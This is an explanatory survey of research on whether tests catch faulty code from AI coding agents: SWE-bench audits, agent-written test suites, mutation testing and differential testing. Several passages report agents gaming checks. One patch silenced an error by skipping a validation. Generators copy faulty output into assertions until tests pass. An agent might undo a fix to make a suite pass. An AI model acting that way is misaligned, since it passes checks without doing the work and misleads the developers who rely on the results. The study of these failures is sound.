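SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull requests that fixed each bug. Developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix an agent might try. Several groups have examined patches that passed, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people screened for quality.

SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) started by running each project's whole test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed tests in the full suite. One patch to Django, a framework for building websites, changed how the software encodes session data, so the existing decoder could no longer read it.

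They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. Using this technique, which they call PatchDiff, they found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the bug report didn't specify what the program should do.

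Based on the certain cases alone, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be close to 30%.

One of the wrong patches removed a symptom without fixing the bug. SymPy, a mathematics library, was rejecting ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. This happened only when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the error disappeared, but SymPy also began to accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

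*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a model to write extra tests, and found 36 tasks that had too few tests across two versions of the benchmark. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test removed a value from both lists of coordinates. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only one list had a missing value.

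Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. It mixed up test names with other text in the log, so some patches that had failed were counted as passing. The extra tests and the corrected program together exposed 345 wrong patches.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, comes from an overlapping group of researchers and covers 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The researchers had models write tests for lines that the old tests didn't run, then write wrong patches that still passed, then write more tests to reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

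Many of those patches passed tests that ran the relevant code. In one Django task, the program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so the code ran and gave the right result with or without the conversion. Twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed.

The audits used different agents and tasks, so the following figures for SWE-bench Verified aren't strictly comparable:

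| Audit | Method | Passing patches | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Each project's full suite | 877 | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Extra tests and inspection of a sample | 877 | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues (*UTBoost*) | Extra tests on 26 weakly tested tasks | 584 | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*) | Extra tests on about half of all tasks | 11,041 | 19.8% |

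The highest figure, from the *SWE-ABS* audit, is also the least certain, because models both wrote the tests and judged which alternative patches were equivalent to the developers' fix. The researchers loosened tests that depended on details of that fix, but some of the 2,184 patches may still have been valid solutions that worked differently.

### Tests that reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any problems in the tasks OpenAI didn't audit.

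In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool show Python type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solved the problem but named the function differently failed before any assertions ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features beyond those in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

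An agent can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. On a Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't ask for. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of both these tests and the models' memory of its tasks.

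Tests that are too strict also make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose the suite in the earlier example accepted only 30% of correct drafts on the easy task, and still accepted 10% of wrong ones. Then c would fall from 0.594 to 0.18, and the share of passing results that are correct would fall from 94% to 82%. The agent would also discard 70% of its correct drafts.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while agents reviewing the same tasks under human supervision did so in 4.1%. Other common faults were overly strict tests and task descriptions that omitted requirements or misled the model. Improving a suite can therefore require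 removing assertions as well as adding them.

### What maintainers reject

A patch that passes every reasonable test may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. In a review published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, judged 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

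The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them, evidently because maintainers disagree or their standards change. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

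Some of these patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected many for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions, so the 50% is not an estimate of how many passing patches were incorrect. The maintainers worked without CI, and the agents couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

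They found few tests that were too strict. In a small sample of failed patches covering 27 bugs, they would have merged a rejected patch for only one bug. OpenAI's rate is much higher, probably because it examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely.

### Security, speed and design

Most tests check that a program does the right thing with the inputs its developers expect, but security also requires that it do nothing harmful with inputs an attacker invents. Suppose an agent writes a function that looks up a customer by pasting the name into a database command. An attacker can enter text that the database runs as a second command, but a test that searches for "Alice" still passes because the function returns the same result as a safe version would.

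Slow code can also pass. A function that finds duplicate bills by comparing every bill with every other makes 45 comparisons for ten bills, which takes no noticeable time, but about 5 billion for 100,000 bills. Stenström's first HTML parser passed its whole conformance suite but was too slow to keep. A test can set a time limit, but running times vary between machines, so a limit loose enough to avoid false alarms will let moderate slowdowns through.

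Behavioural tests cannot check design, and most of the maintainers' complaints about code quality were about design. Even if a team automatically limits the complexity of functions, a reviewer still has to decide whether the code suits the project.

Ordinary tests rarely measure how well a coding agent does its job. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They used the same model throughout, so only the harness, the program around the model, changed. Each release attempted each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

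After months of development, later releases did not solve significantly more tasks than early ones, and they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Performance rose and fell over that period. The researchers traced several declines to particular code changes, each of which had passed all of the project's automated checks.

An ordinary test can confirm that the harness runs a command and returns its output, but it can't show that a change in how the harness presents the output will lead the model to a worse decision later. Declines most often followed changes to code that communicates with the model or chooses which parts of the conversation to send it.

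The study covers only one agent and one model. It uses only 50 tasks, so one more task failing in both runs lowers a release's score by two percentage points, and some of the smaller rises and falls could be luck. The doubling in cost is harder to attribute to luck, and a test that counted tokens on a few fixed tasks might have caught it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that developers leave full benchmarks out of CI because of the expense. Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week, so repeating the study's evaluation for each release would take about 1,000 agent runs a week.

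## Can agents write the missing tests themselves?

Agents can write hundreds of tests in a few minutes, and most of the tests that strong agents write are valid. But when agents had to write whole suites from specifications, even the best ones missed nearly half of the planted faults. An agent that bases its tests on existing code can also record a bug as the expected behavior. Agents find more faults when they work from the requirement without seeing the code, and they can use mutation testing to find what their tests still miss.

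### Writing a suite from a specification

Egashira and colleagues gave agents written specifications for 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite for each, without showing them any code. The median specification has about 5,600 words. They scored each suite by the share of mutants it caught, with an average of 74 mutants per application. Before scoring, they ran the suite on the original program and removed every test that failed, because a test that rejects everything would otherwise catch every mutant. In a separate task, the same agents wrote the program from the same specification.

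| Model | Mutants caught | Tests that pass on the original program | Reference tests that the agent's own program passes | Cost of each test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
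| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The best models clearly understood the specifications, since over 94% of the tests they wrote were valid and their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests. When their tests missed a fault, it was usually because they covered the feature but not the combination of inputs that exposed the fault. For example, one specification says that a code-search command accepts several files, but the faulty version ignores every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this fault because it tested the command with only one file, while Claude Opus 5 used two and caught it.

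Other faults went undetected because the assertions were too weak. One program generates completion scripts for several command shells, and a mutant of it produced a script for the wrong shell. Claude Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the wrong script passed.

Even a small share of invalid tests could cause trouble. If 3.9% of a suite's 600 tests were invalid, about 23 tests would reject a correct program. The researchers could remove invalid tests because they had the original program to check them against, but a team building something new has no such program.

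#### How the mutants affect the score

A typical mutation tool makes small mechanical changes, and many of these break so much that almost any test catches them. Egashira and colleagues wanted each mutant to violate a single requirement, so they built them in four steps:

1. They linked each section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and chose up to six of those tests per section.
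2. For each chosen test, an agent changed the program to break the behaviour that the test checks.
3. They kept the three best mutants per section, and an agent narrowed those that made other tests fail.
4. They dropped any mutant that its own test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests caught.

After this narrowing, 73% of the mutants were caught by exactly one reference test, up from 32%. Such mutants are harder to catch by luck. If an agent's suite has a 50% chance of containing an equivalent of any given reference test, it would catch half of the mutants that only one reference test catches, but 97% of those that any of five tests would catch (1 − 0.5⁵). The score of 55.5% is therefore probably lower than the same suite would get with ordinary mutants, and it isn't comparable with the 75.85% that Bitcoin Core's tests achieved.

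The method could also produce unfairly narrow mutants. In a comparison where the agent was not told to avoid this, it made a program fail only for the three website names in the reference test, which another tester would be unlikely to choose. For the benchmark itself, the researchers told the agent to change the logic behind a requirement and checked the mutants for copied values. The reference suite still has an advantage, because it catches every mutant by construction and a new test gets no credit for checking behaviour that the reference suite ignores.

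#### Why the suites miss so much

The agents might have avoided testing details that the specification left unclear. To check this, Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol both the specification and the original program, which it could run. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The model could now get the correct output for any input, so its main difficulty was choosing which inputs to try. The experiment used only this model.

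More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 31.3% of mutants at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at a much higher one, while the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. Suite size also seems to matter. Compared with the reference suites, Sol's were about a fifth as large and Claude Opus 5's were only 9% smaller. But a large suite isn't enough, since Opus still missed 44.5% of the mutants.

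These mutants don't represent the mistakes that agents make, and the researchers ran the suites on the mutants rather than on the agents' own programs. The scores therefore don't measure what share of an agent's own mistakes its tests would catch.

### Tests that record the bug

Few projects have such detailed specifications, so test generators usually work from the code and may copy its bugs into the expected answers.

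Charoosaei and colleagues measured this with the faults they had planted in 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the differences between them. The model wrote a test for the changed lines, and the researchers then ran that test on both the faulty and the correct code. There are four possible outcomes, and tests of `split_bill` can produce all of them if the simplified version is the faulty code:

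| Kind of test | Example assertion | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | `sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100` | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | `split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]` | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | `split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]` | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
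| Invalid | `split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 34]` | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it, depending on the project. In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the call raises that error.

The way the generator works favours this result. The model ran each test on the faulty code and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed. Suppose the model first writes a test that expects `split_bill(100, 3)` to return 34, 33, 33. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned 33, 33, 33. The quickest way to make the test pass is to copy those numbers into it:

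```python
def test_uneven_bill():
    assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]
```

A test that passes on faulty code either enforces the fault or misses it. The model had six turns to make each test pass, so only a test that still failed after those turns could reveal the fault. Many existing tools would have discarded such tests, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept and counted them. The figures therefore reflect the common practice of repairing tests until they pass as much as the model's judgment. A generator that reported failing tests instead of repairing them would do better.

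#### How long the bad tests last

The same study followed 2,480 of these fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. At each one, the researchers planted the same fault in the newer code and ran the test again. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven tests ever began to detect the fault.

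The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. Real bugs might not last as long, because these faults were artificial and could not be reported by users or deliberately fixed by developers. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary development rarely corrects a test that enforces a fault by accident.

If a developer later fixes `split_bill` to include the missing cent, `test_uneven_bill` will fail, and an agent told to make the suite pass may undo the fix. A project therefore needs a rule for accepting new tests, especially if its agents aren't allowed to change them afterwards.

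### Tests that don't follow the code

A different experiment seems to show the opposite problem. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs. They kept only programs for which a model's tests all passed, made small changes to the code, and asked a fresh session of the model to write tests for the new version. The experiment covered 22,374 program variants.

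After changes that altered the program's behaviour, only 66.5% of the new tests passed. More than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program, which the model could not see in that session. In one example, the program reads a number n and then n strings, and counts how many are distinct. The researchers changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so the program ignored the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings that expected 10, but the changed program printed 9.

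Haroon and colleagues conclude that models rely on patterns from their training rather than reading the code closely. That may be true, but the models had no specification, and a program that reads ten strings and ignores the last looks like it has a bug. If `range(n - 1)` had been a mistake, the failing test would have revealed it. The researchers count the test as a failure because they define the new behaviour as correct.

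The different procedures help explain why Charoosaei's generator adopted faults while these models resisted changes. Haroon and colleagues let a model repair tests that didn't compile or run properly, but didn't make it revise the expected answers until they matched the program's output. In both experiments, the model could not determine from the code alone whether a surprising line was a mistake or a new requirement.

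The study's results for harmless changes are harder to excuse. When the researchers made edits such as adding an `else` branch that does nothing, the pass rate still fell to 78.9%. Some of this fall would probably have happened even if the programs had not changed, because the researchers had selected programs on which the first set of tests passed perfectly, and a second attempt would be unlikely to do as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had to try 2,155 Python programs to get perfect tests for 100.

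Pass rates also differed greatly between models. After changes in behaviour, 82.9% of GPT-5 Mini's tests passed, compared with 56.2% for GPT-5.2 and 40.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a smaller model.

New suites also had little in common with old ones. After a change in behaviour, only 29% of new tests ran the same lines as an earlier test, and after a harmless change only 18% did. Branch coverage fell from 76% to 61% after changes in behaviour and to 69% after harmless ones. A team that asks an agent to regenerate its tests after every edit could therefore lose good tests, even when the edit changes nothing that users would notice. Keeping the old suite and adding to it avoids this.

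### Tests that agents write while fixing bugs

Agents often write tests as part of another job, such as fixing a reported bug. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see whether this helps (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*). In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted the 500 tasks with a prompt that advised testing edge cases but let the models decide the details.

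Models that wrote tests more often didn't consistently solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 created a test file in only 2.4% of its tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 83.6% and solved the most, 74.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the tests contributed.

In the other 2,000 runs, the researchers changed the prompt. They asked two models to write a new test file for each task and told two others not to write any.

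| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model started or stopped writing tests as asked | Solved with the original prompt | Solved with the new prompt | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93% | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 37% | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68% | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 75% | 300 | 291 | −33% |

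None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. One run per prompt is too few to tell how much of that was chance.

Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code in the command line. The researchers didn't count either as writing a test, so the result doesn't show that running code is useless. The projects in SWE-bench are also mature and have large test suites, so a new test file may have added little to what the agent could learn from the existing ones.

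The new files also weren't very good tests. Chen and colleagues found that agents mostly printed values instead of checking them. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand a bug, but it doesn't make a test fail when the value is wrong, so the file is of little use as a regression test.

The results are also compatible with a modest benefit from writing tests. Both models told not to write tests solved slightly fewer tasks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the plausible range runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 points better. A team might accept that risk to halve its input tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that agents do equally well without writing tests.

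### Starting from the requirement

If code misleads a test writer, an agent could write the tests before it sees any code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tried this in *On the risk of coding before testing* with five models, most of them small or inexpensive. Each model wrote ten solutions to short Python problems, and the researchers kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They then compared two sets of tests for these faulty programs: one that the model wrote in the same conversation as the code, and one that a fresh session of the model wrote from the task description alone.

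Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests that followed the faulty code. All five models did better with the description alone. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

The code itself, rather than the longer conversation, seems to be the cause. In another experiment, every model started a new conversation, and some received the code along with the description. Their fault detection rate was on average 13 percentage points lower than that of models given only the description. With the code alone, the rate was just 2 points lower still, so models that could see the code apparently made little use of the description.

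The number of tests and their coverage don't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and reviewed its own tests, and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Line coverage was above 94% for nearly every method. Tests from the description were often less likely to run an input on which the two programs differed, yet they detected more faults, which suggests that their expected answers were better. Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code or check their own work didn't remove the problem.

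For `split_bill`, an agent that reads "the shares must add up to the total" can test that rule directly. If it instead reads `total_cents // people`, it is likely to work out what the line returns and write a test that expects 33, 33, 33. What the agent can see matters more than whether the code or the tests are written first, so a team that already has the code could still get independent tests from a session without access to it.

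Tests written from the description still missed 75% of the faults, partly because the researchers left out the faults that were easiest to detect and used the hardest remaining one for each problem. The same model had also already misread or mishandled each task, and it may repeat the misunderstanding in a fresh session. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't report how often tests written from the description would reject correct code, which a team would need to know before relying on them.

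This approach needs a written requirement. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the detailed specification with the developers' own documentation for 30 of their applications, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 40% fewer tests, and the share of mutants its tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A rough description can be enough for small problems, since the models Konstantinou tested still did better with deliberately vague descriptions than with the code.

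In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model write test inputs from the messages developers attach to their changes. Adding an average of only 17 words to uninformative messages significantly increased the number of bugs found. Their method looks for crashes and memory errors, so the extra words helped the model choose inputs, not work out the expected outputs.

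### Using a separate author

A team could also have one agent write the code and another write the tests. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) partly separates these tasks. One agent turns a bug report into a structured requirement that covers how to reproduce the problem and what should happen instead. A second agent uses the requirement to write a patch and, independently, tests to check it. If the patch fails the tests, the system can revise the requirement and try again.

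The system resolved 17.4% more issues on average than the methods it was compared with. This gain comes from the whole system, including the better bug description, so it doesn't measure what independent tests contribute.

Using a different model adds some independence, but perhaps not much. Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The combined suites caught 59% of all the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone. (The 54% is lower than Claude's average of 55.5% because larger applications have more mutants and so count for more.) Each of the two weaker models caught more than 200 mutants that the others missed, but 41% of the mutants got past all three.

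### Aiming tests at particular faults

An agent can also use surviving mutants to find cases it has overlooked and write tests for them. Few agents do this without instructions. Claude Opus 5 tried it more often than the other models in Egashira's analysis, but in only 33 of the 165 applications.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta uses to write tests that protect against privacy bugs in apps such as WhatsApp and Messenger. Given a description of a past bug, a model writes a similar bug into existing code, and the system checks that the faulty version still compiles and passes the current tests. The system then uses a second prompt to check whether the faulty version behaves differently from the original. If it does, the model writes a test that should pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version,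 and the system runs the test to confirm this.

For `split_bill`, a past complaint about missing cents could lead the model to write the simplified version as a mutant. Both existing tests pass on this mutant, which shows a gap in the suite. A test that splits 100 cents three ways and expects 34, 33, 33 passes on the careful version and fails on the mutant, so it could be added to the suite before any agent simplifies the code.

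Between October and December 2024, Meta applied the system to 10,795 classes, which are units of code that group related functions. It produced 4,660 mutants that the model considered different from the original, and 571 tests, about one for every eight mutants. Nearly half of the tests, 277, didn't run any new lines, so a tool that selected tests by line coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Some of the tests that weren't relevant to privacy were useful because they covered unusual cases. The researchers work at Meta. Someone had screened the Messenger tests by hand before the engineers saw them, so acceptance might be lower without that step. The system used Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model than those available now.

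*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of short Java programs. Its method shows a model the mutants that its tests missed and asks for more tests. The scores are not comparable with the 55.5% for whole applications, because the programs are far smaller and the model received feedback from the same kind of mutants that determined its score.

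Mutation-guided generation is limited because it treats the current code as correct. If an agent had already simplified `split_bill`, the system would accept only tests that pass on the simplified version, and could then produce `test_uneven_bill` as a regression test. The Foster system leaves it to the engineers who review each test to judge whether the tested behaviour is correct. A team that wants to protect existing behaviour should generate the tests before the agent starts editing, and check their expected answers.

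### Keeping tests that fail

Most test generators discard failing tests, although a failure may indicate a bug. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and protect against future regressions, from catching tests, which are meant to fail on a faulty change before it reaches users. Only hardening tests can join the suite immediately, because a catching test would block every later change until somebody resolved the failure.

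Meta's mutation system sometimes produced catching tests by accident. These tests failed on a proposed change, and the system's rules required it to discard them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes checking whether such a test passes on the version before the change. If it does, the test shows a difference in behaviour between the two versions, which the researchers call a weak catch.

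By that definition, nearly all the failing tests in Haroon's experiment were weak catches, because they failed on the changed program and passed on the original. They found a bug only if the change was unintended. For example, the test that expected 10 strings caught a bug if `range(n - 1)` was a slip, but the test is wrong if the developer meant to ignore the last string.

The request that led to the edit can sometimes show whether a failing test has caught a mistake or is out of date. If a developer asked an agent only to simplify `split_bill`, and a test that expects 34, 33, 33 starts to fail, the failure is good evidence of a mistake, since the shares should not have changed. If the developer asked for a new way of dividing bills, the test could be out of date, and somebody has to compare it with the new requirement.

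## What can be done before an agent edits thinly tested code?

Example-based tests written by agents often miss faults or treat faulty output as correct, so a team with few tests needs to get expected answers elsewhere. They can come from the existing program or from rules that every correct version must obey. It helps to build these checks before the agent starts, while the old behaviour is still available. Property-based tests, which check such rules, have the best evidence, because agents have used them to find dozens of previously unknown bugs in established software. The evidence for the other methods is mostly case reports.

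| Method | Source of the expected answer | Main assumption | Catches the lost cent in `split_bill`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation test | Saved output of the current code | Current behaviour is worth keeping | If a saved bill leaves a remainder |
| Differential test | The old version, run alongside the new one | The same, and the old version still runs | On most random bills |
| Property-based test | A general rule | The rule is right | On most random bills |
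| End-to-end test | What a user should see | The chosen path reaches the fault | If the path includes an uneven bill |
| Type check | Declared kinds of value | The fault changes the kind of value | No |

Osmani's November 2026 account of Anthropic's Claude Code team recommends end-to-end, property-based and differential tests. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of that team's code. The account is evidence of what one experienced team does, but it doesn't establish how well the tests work, because it gives no fault rates with and without them and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

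### Finding the gaps first

A team can use mutation testing to look for gaps in only the functions that the agent is about to change:

1. Mutate those functions, run the existing tests and list the mutants that survive.
2. Look for what the survivors have in common, and write a test for it.
3. Run the survivors again, and read any that remain to see whether they matter.

Here are four mutants of the careful version of `split_bill`:

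| Change | Shares of 100 cents for three people | Two existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| `share + 1` becomes `share - 1` | 32, 33, 33 | pass |
| `people - left_over` becomes `people + left_over` | 34, 33, 33, 33, 33 | pass |
| The part that adds `[share + 1] * left_over` disappears | 33, 33 | pass |
| `[share]` becomes `[share - 1]` | 34, 32, 32 | fail |

All three survivors go wrong only when a bill leaves a cent over, so one test with an uneven bill kills them all.

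Mutation testing can be slow. With a two-minute test suite and 50 mutants, it takes up to 100 minutes on one machine. Meta's mutation system has shown that models can write tests to fill gaps in a suite, but none of the experiments so far measures whether agents break less code when a team fills those gaps first.

### Recording what the code does now

A characterisation test saves the current output for a chosen input and fails if the output later changes. It needs no specification, which makes it the easiest test to write for old code, but it also records existing faults as correct output. If the code already drops left-over cents from a three-way split, the saved output will be 33, 33, 33.

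SE-ML's *Verification-First Engineering* suggests that anyone reviewing an AI-written test should ask whether it validates the requirement or only confirms what the code does. A label can keep the answer with the test:

```python
# RECORDED from the code on 5 December 2026.
# Nobody has checked this answer against the requirement.
def test_recorded_uneven_bill():
    assert sorted(split_bill(100, 3)) == [33, 33, 34]
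```

Keeping recorded tests in their own folder also helps. If one fails after a bug fix, a developer or agent can see from its location that the old answer may have been wrong. Once somebody has checked the answer against the requirement, they can move the test to the main suite. Sorting the shares keeps the test from also recording who pays the extra cent, which the requirement leaves open. Code that uses the date or random numbers needs a fixed clock and a fixed random seed, or its output will stop matching the recorded answer even when nobody has changed the code.

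Agents can write these tests in bulk. In Meta's ProgramBench, released in May 2026, an agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains how another agent wrote the tests for the benchmark's 200 programs by trying inputs on the originals. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program.

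Running tests against a dummy program is an easy way to reject those that check nothing. It doesn't reject weak tests, because a test that only checks for some output may also fail on the dummy. Running the tests against mutants, which are copies of the code with deliberately planted bugs, is a stricter check. The procedure also treats any bug in the original program as correct behavior, which suits a benchmark about copying programs but not a team that wants its bugs fixed.

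### Running the old and new versions together

A differential test keeps the old version and runs both versions on the same inputs. Ladybird's developers did this with their JavaScript engine, and Carlini's agents used GCC as a reference for their C compiler. For `split_bill`, it takes a few lines:

```python
from random import randint

for _ in range(1000):
    total_cents, people = randint(0, 100_000), randint(1, 10)
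    old = sorted(old_split_bill(total_cents, people))
    new = sorted(split_bill(total_cents, people))
    assert old == new, (total_cents, people)
```

The simplified version gives a different answer for about 71% of these random bills, so the test would fail within a few tries.

The inputs can also come from recorded use of the program, which shows what people really do but may lack rare cases. Random inputs reach more rare cases but also include some that nobody would enter. If the program changes stored data, both versions must start from identical copies. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) recommends comparing the returned value and everything else that matters outside the function, including saved files, network requests and errors.

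Some differences are harmless, such as spacing or the order of the shares, and the test has to remove them before comparing. Each rule that removes a kind of difference also prevents the test from detecting it. Sorting the shares is safe here, but a rule that ignored differences of one cent per person would hide the fault the test is meant to detect.

Other differences are intended, and Osmani advises keeping a list of approved changes for these. If the old function crashes when the number of people is zero and the new one gives a clear error message, the list can allow a different error for zero people. An entry that allowed any error to differ would be too broad. Each entry needs a reason and somebody's approval, because otherwise regressions can be added to the list as if they were intended.

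#### Evidence from translation and rewriting

This method suits translations of old code, which are supposed to behave the same as the original. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) tested Java translations of three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. Both versions ran on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the outside systems they depended on. An agent searched for inputs that reached new branches, and an analyser identified the conditions that stopped the search from going deeper.

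The tests reached nearly every branch of the two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in a company's internal program. The Java and COBOL outputs matched in every accepted test. The translations could still differ from the originals in branches that no test reached, or on untested inputs to the branches that were reached. Three programs are too few to estimate how often translations fail.

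assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes experiments that suggest why reading the changes isn't enough. Agents received a finished reorganisation of a company's code, with one piece of behaviour removed, and a log in which an earlier session had approved the work. When the code had only moved and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, agents restored the missing behaviour in 36 of 36 sessions. After a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74.

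The size of the rewrite may not be the main reason. In another rewrite, each old check still had one matching rule in the new code, and agents restored the missing rule in all 11 sessions. A differential test runs both versions, so it doesn't depend on such a visible match, but the experiments didn't compare agents that had this test with agents that didn't.

### A game rebuilt without a definition of correct

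*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how Heumann and several collaborators used agents to decompile an old first-person shooter, that is, to reconstruct readable source code from the compiled game. The first month seemed to go well. Three agents wrote C++ code while a fourth reviewed it. They translated about 80% of the game, and it started, showed its main menu and loaded maps.

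The code was easy to read but wrong in many places. The agents had used incorrect types and data layouts, invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads of the game's settings with far slower table lookups.

The reviewing agent had the original game as a reference, but the team had never defined what counted as correct. Because the team also wanted to modernise the game and run it on other systems, the reviewer couldn't tell which differences from the original were mistakes. It often accepted a difference because the agent that wrote the code had justified it in a comment.

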